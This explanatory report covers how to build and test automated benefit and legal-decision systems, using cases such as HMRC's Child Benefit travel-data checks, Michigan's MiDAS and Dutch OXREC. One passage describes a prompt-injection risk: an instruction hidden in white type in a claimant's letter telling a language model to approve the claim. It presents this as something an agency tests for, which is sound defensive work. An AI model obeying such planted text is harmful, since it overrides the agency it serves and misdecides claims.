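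These five models are behind the best available in December 2026. Newer ones probably produce less broken code, but silent faults haven't disappeared. Han and colleagues took 50 functions at random from their tax project and used Claude Code, a programming agent, to try to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's version of each always gave the same result as the reference version. It proved this for 43 and found an input that gave different results for each of the other seven. Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of the seven. In one, its code looked for a spouse's birth date under "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon. The program ran normally but never gave anyone the exemption for a spouse over 65. In the seventh, the reference was wrong. It gave some widowed taxpayers 400,000 dollars where the instructions specified 200,000.

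Comments in the code can also mislead an inspector. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4, a model from 2023, translate four legal statements into code. Three translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. One imposed a duty on the wrong people, although its comments described the duty correctly. A test of four statements on an old model is weak evidence about error rates, but the example is a good reason to test what code does as well as read its comments.

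### Mistakes that other models approved

One possible remedy is to have more models check the first one's work. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system but doesn't name the models used. One agent invented a situation, wrote rules for the relevant GDPR article and extracted the facts. Four others scored the realism of the situation, the format of the rules, the logic and the law. If the average score was too low, the first agent tried again.

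About 400 samples passed the agents' checks. People then selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed the result. Because the samples were selected this way, the study can't show how often the system fails, but the bad samples show what the checking agents missed.

In one example, a manufacturer hires a medical provider to check whether its machine operators are fit for work. The provider may lawfully handle their health data under an exception for occupational medicine. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for anxiety scores and details of medication. The generated rules applied the exception to the whole programme instead of to each organisation separately, so they allowed the employer to have the data even though the law did not.

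In another case, a woman asked a company for a copy of her data. Companies should check who is asking before they send data, but the rules made passing the identity check a condition of having the right to a copy. Until she passed, the program treated her as having no such right. A housing-allowance program with the same fault would refuse Anna because her identity check was still pending, instead of waiting for the result.

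A third case concerned whether a company could start pre-ticking the consent box for advertising. The rules handled this correctly, but the extracted facts described the company's existing design, in which customers ticked the box themselves. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the fact-extracting agent sometimes returned no facts, and the rules then produced "false", which happened to be the expected answer. Anyone checking only the final answers would have marked those cases as correct.

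People also need to decide which conditions a program can check. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) gave four models 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers. Each model classified every condition as one that a fixed procedure could settle or one that needed judgement. GPT-4o put 41 in the first category and Llama 3.1 put 145.

Picking the more cautious model doesn't solve this. On the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o became the least cautious and treated 17 of the 24 conditions that require judgement as fixed. An agency that relied on its output would have automated those judgements without anyone noticing. The four models are old, and another model supplied most of the reference answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes later added was even less cautious. Lawyers should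 decide which conditions are fixed and which require judgement, as they did with Anna's allowance and her debt.

### Testing a model that decides directly

Some agencies will still want a model to decide cases directly, or at least to recommend decisions, when the facts come in letters and reports. Accuracy measured from one attempt at each case is a poor guide to whether such a model treats people consistently.

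Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. Each model answered every question six times. The study's stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on the stricter score, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 and 63.0 percent.

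If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try score is 83 percent. But the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is 33 percent, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer.

These questions weren't about law, more than half included images, and the researchers had picked questions that some models got wrong. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a model would misjudge a benefit claim. But an agency can borrow the method, especially the use of several versions of each question. When one of the 12 best models failed any of a question's four versions, it usually failed only one, so testing a single version would often have missed the problem.

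For a housing allowance, the agency could start with the cases in its answer key, then make five kinds of change.

The agency submits the same file many times to see whether the model's answer changes. If the model gives a different answer one time in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once is 41 percent with five runs and 88 percent with 20. Stable answers can still be wrong, as Anna's appeal against her 310 euros showed.

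Rewording the facts without changing their meaning should not change the decision. Anna should still get 400 euros if "My son earns 300 euros at a bakery" becomes "the bakery pays my boy €300 a month". In Rhodes' study, GPT-4o changed 44 percent of its answers on borderline conditions after this kind of rewording, compared with 7 percent on clear ones.

The agency changes details that should not matter, such as Anna's name, the order of her documents or the politeness of her letter, and checks that the decision stays the same. It should also change details that do matter, such as the son's age from 16 to 18, and check that the allowance falls from 400 to 310 euros. Otherwise a model that ignored most of the file would pass.

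**Superseded law.** Suppose parliament lowers the 80 percent rate to 75 percent from January. Anna's December allowance should stay at 400 euros and her January allowance should be 367.50. The agency can make the test harder by leaving the old Act in the file beside the new one. Models can miss a changed detail in a familiar problem. Kelly and colleagues found that in about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead.

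Text in a claimant's letter can mislead a language model. The letter might contain an instruction to approve the claim, hidden in white type, or cite a court ruling that doesn't exist. The agency tests for this by comparing the system's results with and without such text. A false citation can mislead officials too, but they won't mistake a sentence in a letter for an order from their employer, as a model might.

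The agency should report how many people would have received different decisions in different runs, as well as the average. If a model wrongly refuses one claimant and wrongly approves another in the same half of the runs, the total number of approvals can stay the same in every run. Running the model three times on each live case and referring any disagreement to an official would catch some of this instability, but not the errors the model makes every time.

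*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, gave GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war-crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment in effect tests whether irrelevant details influence decisions. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and was little affected by sympathy, and prompts designed to make it behave more like the judges had limited success.

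Whether ignoring sympathy made the model the better judge depends on the decision. For Anna's allowance, ignoring it would be right, because the Act fixes the amount. In deciding whether to waive her 900-euro debt, though, an official may have to consider her circumstances. A test of a 2024 model on one invented appeal also can't show how current models would handle either decision.

### AI arbitrators and judges

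Models have begun to draft decisions in arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit, opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Claims can be worth up to 25,000 dollars, according to the National Law Review. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and on expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

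The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system that both parties must opt in to. They submit their arguments and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator can edit the analysis. The system next drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in the reasoning before the award is final.

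The association advertises savings of at least 35 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. It has little experience to base these figures on, because the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Such savings also would not show that the awards are right. To check that, somebody would have to compare the system's awards with awards reached independently on the same files.

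Arbitrators also use general-purpose models on their own initiative. On 22 April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court asked whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties chose, and they had chosen a person to decide. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

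A similar challenge might fail in the United States, where federal law gives courts few grounds to overturn an award and they generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. Law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the point. California's Senate voted in January 2026 for a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. It is also unclear whether US courts would enforce an award that no human had signed, even if both parties had agreed to one.

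Judges have begun to use models for narrower tasks. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax tribunal judge disclosed that he had used an AI tool to summarise documents while preparing a decision on a procedural application. He checked the summaries, did not use the tool for legal research and took responsibility for the decision.

The arbitration approach doesn't transfer easily to a benefits agency, because Anna can't take her claim to another agency, while two building firms can refuse the AI Arbitrator and use the ordinary procedure. Under the association's guidance, arbitrators should exercise independent judgement, check a tool's output against trusted sources and tell the parties that they used it. An agency whose officials sign decisions drafted by a language model should require at least as much of them, and give them enough time to do it for each file.

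## Checking the data a decision rests on

Even correct rules can lead to wrong decisions if the facts are wrong. Anna Berg, for example, lost her December allowance because of the payment dates in the wage register. To prevent such errors, somebody has to find out what each record means before any decision relies on it.

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used travel records to look for families who were still receiving Child Benefit after moving abroad. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families and may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so payments can continue for years after a move. It opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended payment in each, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Most of the claimants turned out to be entitled to the benefit.

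The process was only partly automated. Travel records determined which families came to the attention of HMRC staff, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff then decided whether to suspend payments and end claims. But the staff no longer began with the check most likely to show that a record was misleading.

### What a record shows, and about whom

A database field may record a different event from the one that matters in law. HMRC's travel data came mainly from passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before departure. These details show that somebody intended to travel, and they stay in the database even if that person never boards. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives the example of a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

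To get Child Benefit, a parent must ordinarily live in the UK. HMRC could conclude from a travel booking that a parent no longer did so only by assuming that she had boarded, stayed away for at least 12 weeks and made her home elsewhere. Even if all three were true, she might still qualify, for instance as a government employee posted overseas or under an international agreement. It helps to list the assumptions needed to draw a conclusion from each data field, with the evidence for each assumption.

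The next step is to find out who recorded the data and why, because people take most care over the details they need themselves. Airlines supply passenger details because immigration law requires it, not to establish where a family lives. An employer reporting wages for tax may have to get the payment date right but have no reason to record which month's work the payment covers. It is worth asking the clerks who enter the data as well as the database managers, because the clerks know which boxes people fill in with a guess.

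An agency also needs to know how complete and current its records are. HMRC's pilot and first rollout used only flight data, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry had a record of leaving but none of returning. Britain doesn't currently collect border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's records of arrivals weren't in the systems from which it shares data. A missing return record therefore didn't prove that someone was still abroad. An agency can measure such gaps by counting how many records are correct for a few hundred people whose movements it knows from other evidence.

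Someone also has to match the records to people. HMRC sent the Home Office each claimant's name, date of birth, address and National Insurance number. A National Insurance number identifies one person, but it helps only if the other database contains it too. Otherwise the match depends on details that people share, misspell or change. Suppose Anna flies out as Anna Berg, marries abroad and flies home under her new name. A strict matching rule finds the first flight and misses the second, so she appears to have left for good. A looser rule would find her return, but it would also match more claimants to other people's journeys. Staff can compare the two rules by checking random samples of matched and unmatched records by hand.

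Gaps in data tend to affect some groups far more than others. Many people in Northern Ireland cross the land border by road and fly from or to Dublin Airport, which the Home Office has no data from. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 (90 percent) of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the first rollout were eligible.

Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that an HMRC director suggested to MPs that the pilot had been too small to reveal this, since it had probably looked at only 140 Northern Irish cases. That isn't very convincing, because if 90 percent of those 140 were eligible, as in the rollout, HMRC would have had about 126 eligible claimants, compared with about 64 at the pilot's average rate. Anyone who had counted Northern Ireland separately would have noticed the difference.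 HMRC had trouble counting the group even later. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament that 346 enquiries had gone to Northern Ireland, less than half the true number.

The last check is to look for a second source that could contradict the first. HMRC had a good one in its PAYE payroll tax records, because a parent with a continuing job in the UK has probably not emigrated. Reading the records takes some judgement, since a company director may be on a British payroll while living abroad, and a pension can look like a wage.

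A second source has gaps too. Payroll records don't cover self-employed people or parents without a job, so the lack of a payroll entry doesn't confirm that somebody has left. The second source also has to be independent of the first. If a population register takes its addresses from the tax authority, finding the same address in both doesn't confirm that the address is correct.

Some contradictions were already in HMRC's own files. The first rollout included claims for children born after the family's supposed time abroad.

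### How the payroll check disappeared

HMRC knew about most of these limitations from the start. The Home Office had advised that HMRC could use its data to start an enquiry but not to establish residence. For the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then looked these people up in the payroll records and removed 12 percent of them. After a few other removals, HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61 percent of the claimants ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments.

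HMRC planned to staff the full rollout with people who had done similar work on tax credits. They weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff and considered the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Nobody formally assessed the risk. The case for expansion was still based on the pilot's results, which HMRC had obtained with the check in place.

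The search period also changed, from the previous 12 months in the pilot to five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The Home Office was matching about the same proportion of claimants as before, so the totals looked normal. But an old trip with no recorded return could now flag a family that had been home for years. Checking the dates on a handful of matches would probably have revealed the change.

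HMRC also rewrote its letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), because some of them might still qualify under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The new letter had 14 pages and 73 questions. HMRC never tested it, but believes most claimants in the rollout received it.

The rollout began in August with a few hundred enquiries a week and expanded from mid-September. HMRC realised around mid-October, as calls increased, that it needed to act. But in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week.

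### Counting the people who were eligible

The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the first rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that payroll records cleared. The figures are from April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
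| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The last two groups of cleared claimants in the rollout total 14,156, or 59 percent. In January, HMRC had told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants by the end of December. That number should have risen by April as HMRC closed more cases, but it fell by almost 2,900.

The cause was a recording error. HMRC's early figures included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks's corrected table shows 12,800 claimants confirmed eligible at the end of December, with another 10,000 cases open. The January figure was therefore about 4,200 too high. By 27 July, about 14,400 claimants had been found eligible and 9,300 ineligible (39 percent), with about 100 cases open. A press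 statement from the National Audit Office mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327 who were cleared through payroll records after HMRC had stopped their payments.

None of these categories is entirely reliable. In the rollout, HMRC eventually let people confirm by telephone that they still lived in the UK, without sending documents, and its late payroll check was more lenient than the pilot's, so some people it counted as eligible may not have been. HMRC also counted people as ineligible if it ended their payments because they didn't reply. Some of them may have emigrated, but others may still have lived in the UK and not replied because they had moved house or couldn't face 73 questions.

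Appeals give some idea of the second problem. According to The Detail, about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned. HMRC originally reported non-compliance in nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries, in a letter that the Treasury Committee (2025) published, while the auditors' figure is 61 percent. The overturned findings probably explain the difference.

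Early results were especially misleading. At the end of December only 8 percent of closed cases were ineligible, but two months later 41 percent were. People who still lived in the UK had a strong reason to answer quickly, while HMRC had to wait before closing the cases of those who didn't answer.

The missing payroll check explains why more than 5,000 families lost payments that HMRC could have left in place by checking its own records. It does not explain why the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54 to 38 percent, because both percentages include the people whom payroll records cleared. Without them, the share is 61 percent in the pilot and 49 percent in the rollout, so a gap remains. HMRC attributes this gap to the telephone confirmations. The five-year search period may also have contributed, by bringing in people who had long since returned, but the published figures can't separate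 the two causes.

### HMRC's correction and the second rollout

HMRC had good reasons to try the travel data. It estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million a year, or 2 percent of Child Benefit spending, and undeclared moves abroad are one of the main causes. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had assumed for the first year, but it opened fewer enquiries than planned. The auditors want HMRC to keep trying new methods while controlling the risks better.

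HMRC also changed the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging. It restored a simplified payroll check on 29 October and stopped opening new enquiries. By mid-November, it had automatically resumed the 5,327 payments. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to respond and offered compensation to those who could show loss or distress. By April 2026, it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. That total covers only people who asked and could prove their case, though HMRC cites it as a sign that the harm was limited. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their money.

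The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC now checks payroll records before it writes to anyone, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. It asks claimants for two kinds of evidence instead of four. They have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim.

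By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. It found nearly half the claimants in the closed cases ineligible, compared with 39 percent in the first rollout. The final rate could be quite different, since more than four-fifths of the cases were still open.

Marks expects the programme to save less than the government's forecast of £350 million over five years. To recover some of the difference, HMRC is considering deliberately extending the search period, which it had previously done by mistake. It promises not to open enquiries about absences that ended before the person was awarded Child Benefit and to avoid investigating people twice over the same risk.

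### Why an accurate match can flag mostly the wrong people

Better data would have spared many of these families, but even a very accurate match produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 2 percent of claimants have left the country, and a match is 95 percent accurate in both directions. It flags 95 percent of the people who have left and correctly ignores 95 percent of those who haven't. Among 10,000 claimants, the results are:

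| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have left | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Still resident | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 people flagged, or 28 percent, have left. The match is rarely wrong about any one resident, but there are 49 residents for every leaver, so the residents it wrongly flags outnumber the leavers it finds. A program that never flagged anybody would have a higher overall accuracy, at 98 percent.

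HMRC's pilot shows the same effect with real people. Of 200,000 claimants, the match flagged 2,245 who were confirmed ineligible and 1,938 who were eligible or had a job in the UK. If nearly all the people it didn't flag were entitled, it wrongly flagged about 1 percent of entitled claimants, but these people made up 46 percent of the matches investigated. At the same rates, checking all 6.9 million families would flag about 77,000 ineligible claimants and 67,000 others.

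Checking a second source makes the remaining flags more likely to be correct. In the invented example, suppose the agency uses payroll records to clear half the flagged residents and none of the leavers. That leaves 245 residents and 190 leavers, so 44 percent of those still flagged have left, up from 28 percent. This share is still too low to justify stopping payments, even with a threshold of 50 percent. To reach 80 percent, the agency would have to clear all but 47 of the 490 residents.

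An agency can't calculate these figures from a supplier's accuracy claim alone, because the figures also depend on how common the problem is, which the agency should estimate from a random sample of all claimants. It also has to repeat the calculation for each group, since a match that works well in London may mostly flag genuine residents when used in Belfast.

### When one source may be enough, and who has to prove what

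One record is enough to justify asking a question. It should trigger an adverse decision by itself only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The record shows the very fact on which the law turns, without further assumptions.
2. Both databases identify the person by the same unique number, or an official has checked the match.
3. In a random sample of people flagged, the proportion correctly flagged meets the agency's threshold for acting, both overall and in each group that the data might treat differently.
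4. The agency has searched its other records and found nothing that contradicts the first one.
5. The person has received notice and had a realistic chance to answer before losing any money.

If a law bars people from receiving two housing benefits at once, the agency's own payment ledger could meet these conditions. HMRC's travel records and the averaged incomes in Robodebt would fail the first. When data fails a condition, the agency should keep paying while an official investigates.

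HMRC's first rollout in effect required claimants to prove that they had not emigrated. It asked them for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary of their medical records. Parents who had never taken the flight could not provide a return ticket. One advice organisation later suggested that HMRC ask people whether they had travelled.

One argument for putting the burden on the claimant is that a family knows where it lives, while an agency can find it very hard to prove that someone has settled abroad. Someone who has moved also gains nothing by replying to the agency. An internal HMRC report noted that suspending payments had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

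But a month's notice would have produced much the same pressure at little cost. At 2026–27 rates, a family of average size receives about £170 a month. Paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost roughly £1.6 million, compared with estimated savings of £60 million. Suspending the 14,400 eligible claimants for a month withholds about £2.5 million from families entitled to it.

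It is fairer for the agency to prove the fact that justifies stopping or reclaiming a payment, and for the claimant to answer reasonable questions with documents that ordinary people keep. People applying for a new benefit should still show that they qualify, though the agency can look up whatever it already holds. If a claimant disputes a record, the agency should check it with whoever created it. For example, an airline may be able to confirm whether a claimant boarded a flight, which is easier than her proving that she didn't.

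Silence is harder to deal with. If a person doesn't answer a letter and a reminder, and the agency has reason to think both arrived, it can fairly suspend the payment until they reply. It should restore the payment with arrears if they turn out to be entitled. But silence in October is poor evidence that somebody was abroad three years earlier, so the agency needs separate proof before demanding past payments back. That proof matters more when an agency can collect the money itself. Harris-Davison and Grice (2026), in *HMRC bank account raid powers spark concern over burden of proof*, report questions about how HMRC calculates the tax debts it can now take directly from people's bank accounts.

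## Testing the complete system and approving its release

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Its software, MiDAS, compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits people had claimed, and sent the questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14. If someone didn't answer in time, the agency's rules required a finding that the person had intentionally lied or concealed information, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

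Some of the multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even when the person indicated that the mistake was unintentional, and MiDAS couldn't determine anyone's intent. It then issued the notices automatically, with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment. If the person still didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency took any remaining debt from their wages.

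A tester could have confirmed that MiDAS found discrepancies, counted the days and multiplied the overpayment correctly, and still have missed the main fault, a system error. By default, MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as a finding about the person's state of mind. It had other faults, including one much like Robodebt's. In some cases the agency relied on an employer's quarterly wage figures and later discovered that the person hadn't earned the money in the weeks they claimed benefits.

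Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013 and had chosen to receive notices online. In May 2014, after an employee opened a fraud case, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She was no longer claiming and didn't answer. A year later the agency billed her for 7,095 dollars in benefits and a penalty of 28,380 dollars. Grant Bauserman objected in time to a bill for 19,910 dollars, but the agency still took his tax refund while his protest was unresolved, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

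Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. A widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

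The full review covered 49,910 people, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding $20.8 million. In a federal settlement, the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to keep delaying collection during appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A state court approved a separate $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people share it (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, 2024). Many others missed the deadline for bringing a claim, which was six months after they first lost money.

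### Boundary cases, past cases and paired cases

The first tests use invented or old cases, so they can't harm anyone and the agency can repeat them every night. Some are boundary cases, which lie on or next to a point where the legal result changes. For Anna Berg's housing allowance, testers would try household earnings just below and just above 1,000 euros, where the deduction begins. They would also try 2,733 and 2,734 euros, because the allowance reaches zero between those amounts. Testing a son who turns 18 in the middle of a month would show that the Act has no rule for how to treat his earnings that month. Boundary tests are good at finding a "less than" that should be "at most", but they can't find a mistake at a boundary that nobody thought of.

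The next tests use past cases for which independent lawyers have worked out the right answer. They should include every case in which an appeal body corrected the decision, and a case for every fault the agency has repaired, because an update can bring an old fault back. Past cases are of little use for testing a new provision or circumstances that no earlier claimant shared.

A lawyer has to work out the correct result for each test case, but testing cases in pairs can save some of that time. A tester takes two cases that differ in one fact and checks that their results compare as the law requires. The tester doesn't need to know the correct result for either case. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) gives the example of a married couple filing a joint US tax return. If one spouse is disabled, the couple must receive at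 least as much tax relief as a similar couple in which neither spouse is disabled.

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenTaxSolver, the free tax package, against 16 such rules written with legal and tax experts. One rule concerned a tax credit for people on low and moderate incomes. For 2020, married couples filing jointly could not receive it if their income exceeded 56,844 dollars. So if two otherwise identical couples earn more than that and only one claims the credit, both should get the same result. The researchers' tool generated more than 18,000 tests of this rule in 15 minutes, and the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed all of them. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed the equivalent tests.

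In Anna's case, adding a 16-year-old's wages must leave the allowance unchanged, so comparing the results with and without those wages would expose the missing words "aged 18 or over". A pair for MiDAS would be two people with the same discrepancy, one who admits lying and one who says she misread the form. If the program finds intentional fraud in both cases, it is not using the evidence about intent.

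Paired cases can miss an error that affects everyone. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses US tax brackets as an example. A single person pays 10 percent on the first 11,600 dollars of income and 12 percent on the next part, so somebody with 20,000 dollars owes 2,168. A faulty program that charges 12 percent on everything would calculate 2,400, but it would pass a test that only checks whether tax rises with income.

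Comparing rates of change can expose this fault. A rise in income from 10,000 to 11,000 dollars should add 100 dollars of tax, and a rise from 12,000 to 13,000 should add 120, but the faulty program adds 120 both times. The test must check that the rate is higher above the threshold. One formula in the paper only limits how far two rates may differ, so a flat tax would pass it. Even a correct test of this kind can't detect a program that charges everybody 10 dollars too much, so testers still need some cases with known answers.

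### A swapped formula in Dutch probation software

Testing a single case with a known answer could have exposed a mistake that lasted seven years in the Netherlands. The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. Since 2018 it has used OXREC, a formula developed at Oxford University, to estimate their chance of reoffending within two years. OXREC informs advice and doesn't make automated legal decisions, but the same kind of mistake could occur in software that does.

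In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported three mistakes it had found in the program's code. Programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who hadn't. The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. In the formula for general reoffending, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. All three mistakes had been there since the launch.

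The first two errors cancelled out for people with short detentions. The software put them in the wrong category, but the swap then gave them the right formula. A tester who tried only somebody detained for three months would have missed the swap. Testing two otherwise identical people, one detained for a year and one never detained, would have revealed it, because the software rated the detained person's risk too low and the other's too high.

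The inspectorate estimated that OXREC put about 21 percent of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, about 14 percent too low and 7 percent too high. These figures include errors caused by flaws in the method as well as by the coding mistakes. They come from a simulation that tried every possible combination of inputs, so they don't show how many real people received a wrong category. The inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), nevertheless refers to "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The inspectorate did not investigate how the wrong scores affected the service's advice or any sentences.

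OXREC's developers scientifically validated its formula on Dutch data before its launch. They found that it separated reoffenders from others less well than it had in Sweden. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 in the Netherlands and 0.75 in Sweden. They lowered everyone's estimated risk because the original estimates were too high for the Netherlands. But a study of the formula can't reveal a mistake that programmers make when they copy it into another organisation's software. Somebody has to run the finished software and the published formula on the same cases and compare the results.

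### Broken connections, letters and deadlines

Once the calculations are right, testers should deliberately break the connections between systems. They can cut off the tenancy register, slow it down, or make it return a blank, an old record or the same record twice. If the register doesn't respond, the program should leave Anna's payment unchanged and refer her case to an official. To do that, it has to distinguish a missing rent figure from a rent of zero.

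OXREC's software did not make this kind of distinction. It had no field for severe mental illness, so it treated everyone as having none and underestimated the risk for people who had one. The service had also left out migration background, so the software gave every person 30.75 percent of the weight for that factor, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original study. A default like this may produce a reasonable average for a whole population, but it is wrong for each person in it.

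Cutting connections won't reveal a plausible wrong value, such as the two monthly wages in Anna's December record.

Letters need separate tests. Testers can create imaginary claimants, move the system's clock forward and post the letters to colleagues' homes. One claimant might have moved house, another might not have opened her online account for a year, and a third might reply in the last hour before the deadline. The testers should check that each letter arrives in time, that a letter returned undelivered stops the countdown to the deadline, and that lodging an appeal stops debt collection.

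Michigan's agency sent fraud notices to an address where Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, no longer lived. Several later letters came back undelivered, but over about two years the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She accepted that she was responsible for updating her address and that she had reported the wrong wages, though she said she had misreported them by mistake.

A letter can also reach a person without informing them. The agency's new questionnaire didn't warn people that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, although the old one had. Two of the notices that followed had the same title and form number but different contents. Before using such letters, an agency can ask a dozen claimants to read them and explain what they must do, by when, and what will happen if they don't. This test will expose confusing wording, but it can't show how many people will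 reply when the letter concerns their own money.

### Shadow runs and capped pilots

In a shadow run, the complete system processes live cases but its outputs have no effect. Officials still decide the cases and don't see the system's results, because they might start to follow them. Experts then check the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, as with old files. The run has to include dates that are likely to cause errors. Three weeks in mid-May would miss a wage paid on the wrong side of a month-end and a change of rates in January.

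A shadow run shows how often faults occur when the system processes real claimants' data. However, nobody receives a letter, so it can't show who would fail to answer one. A shadow run of MiDAS, for example, would have sent no questionnaires, so nobody could have failed to reply. Investigators would have had to contact a sample of the people it flagged to find out what had happened.

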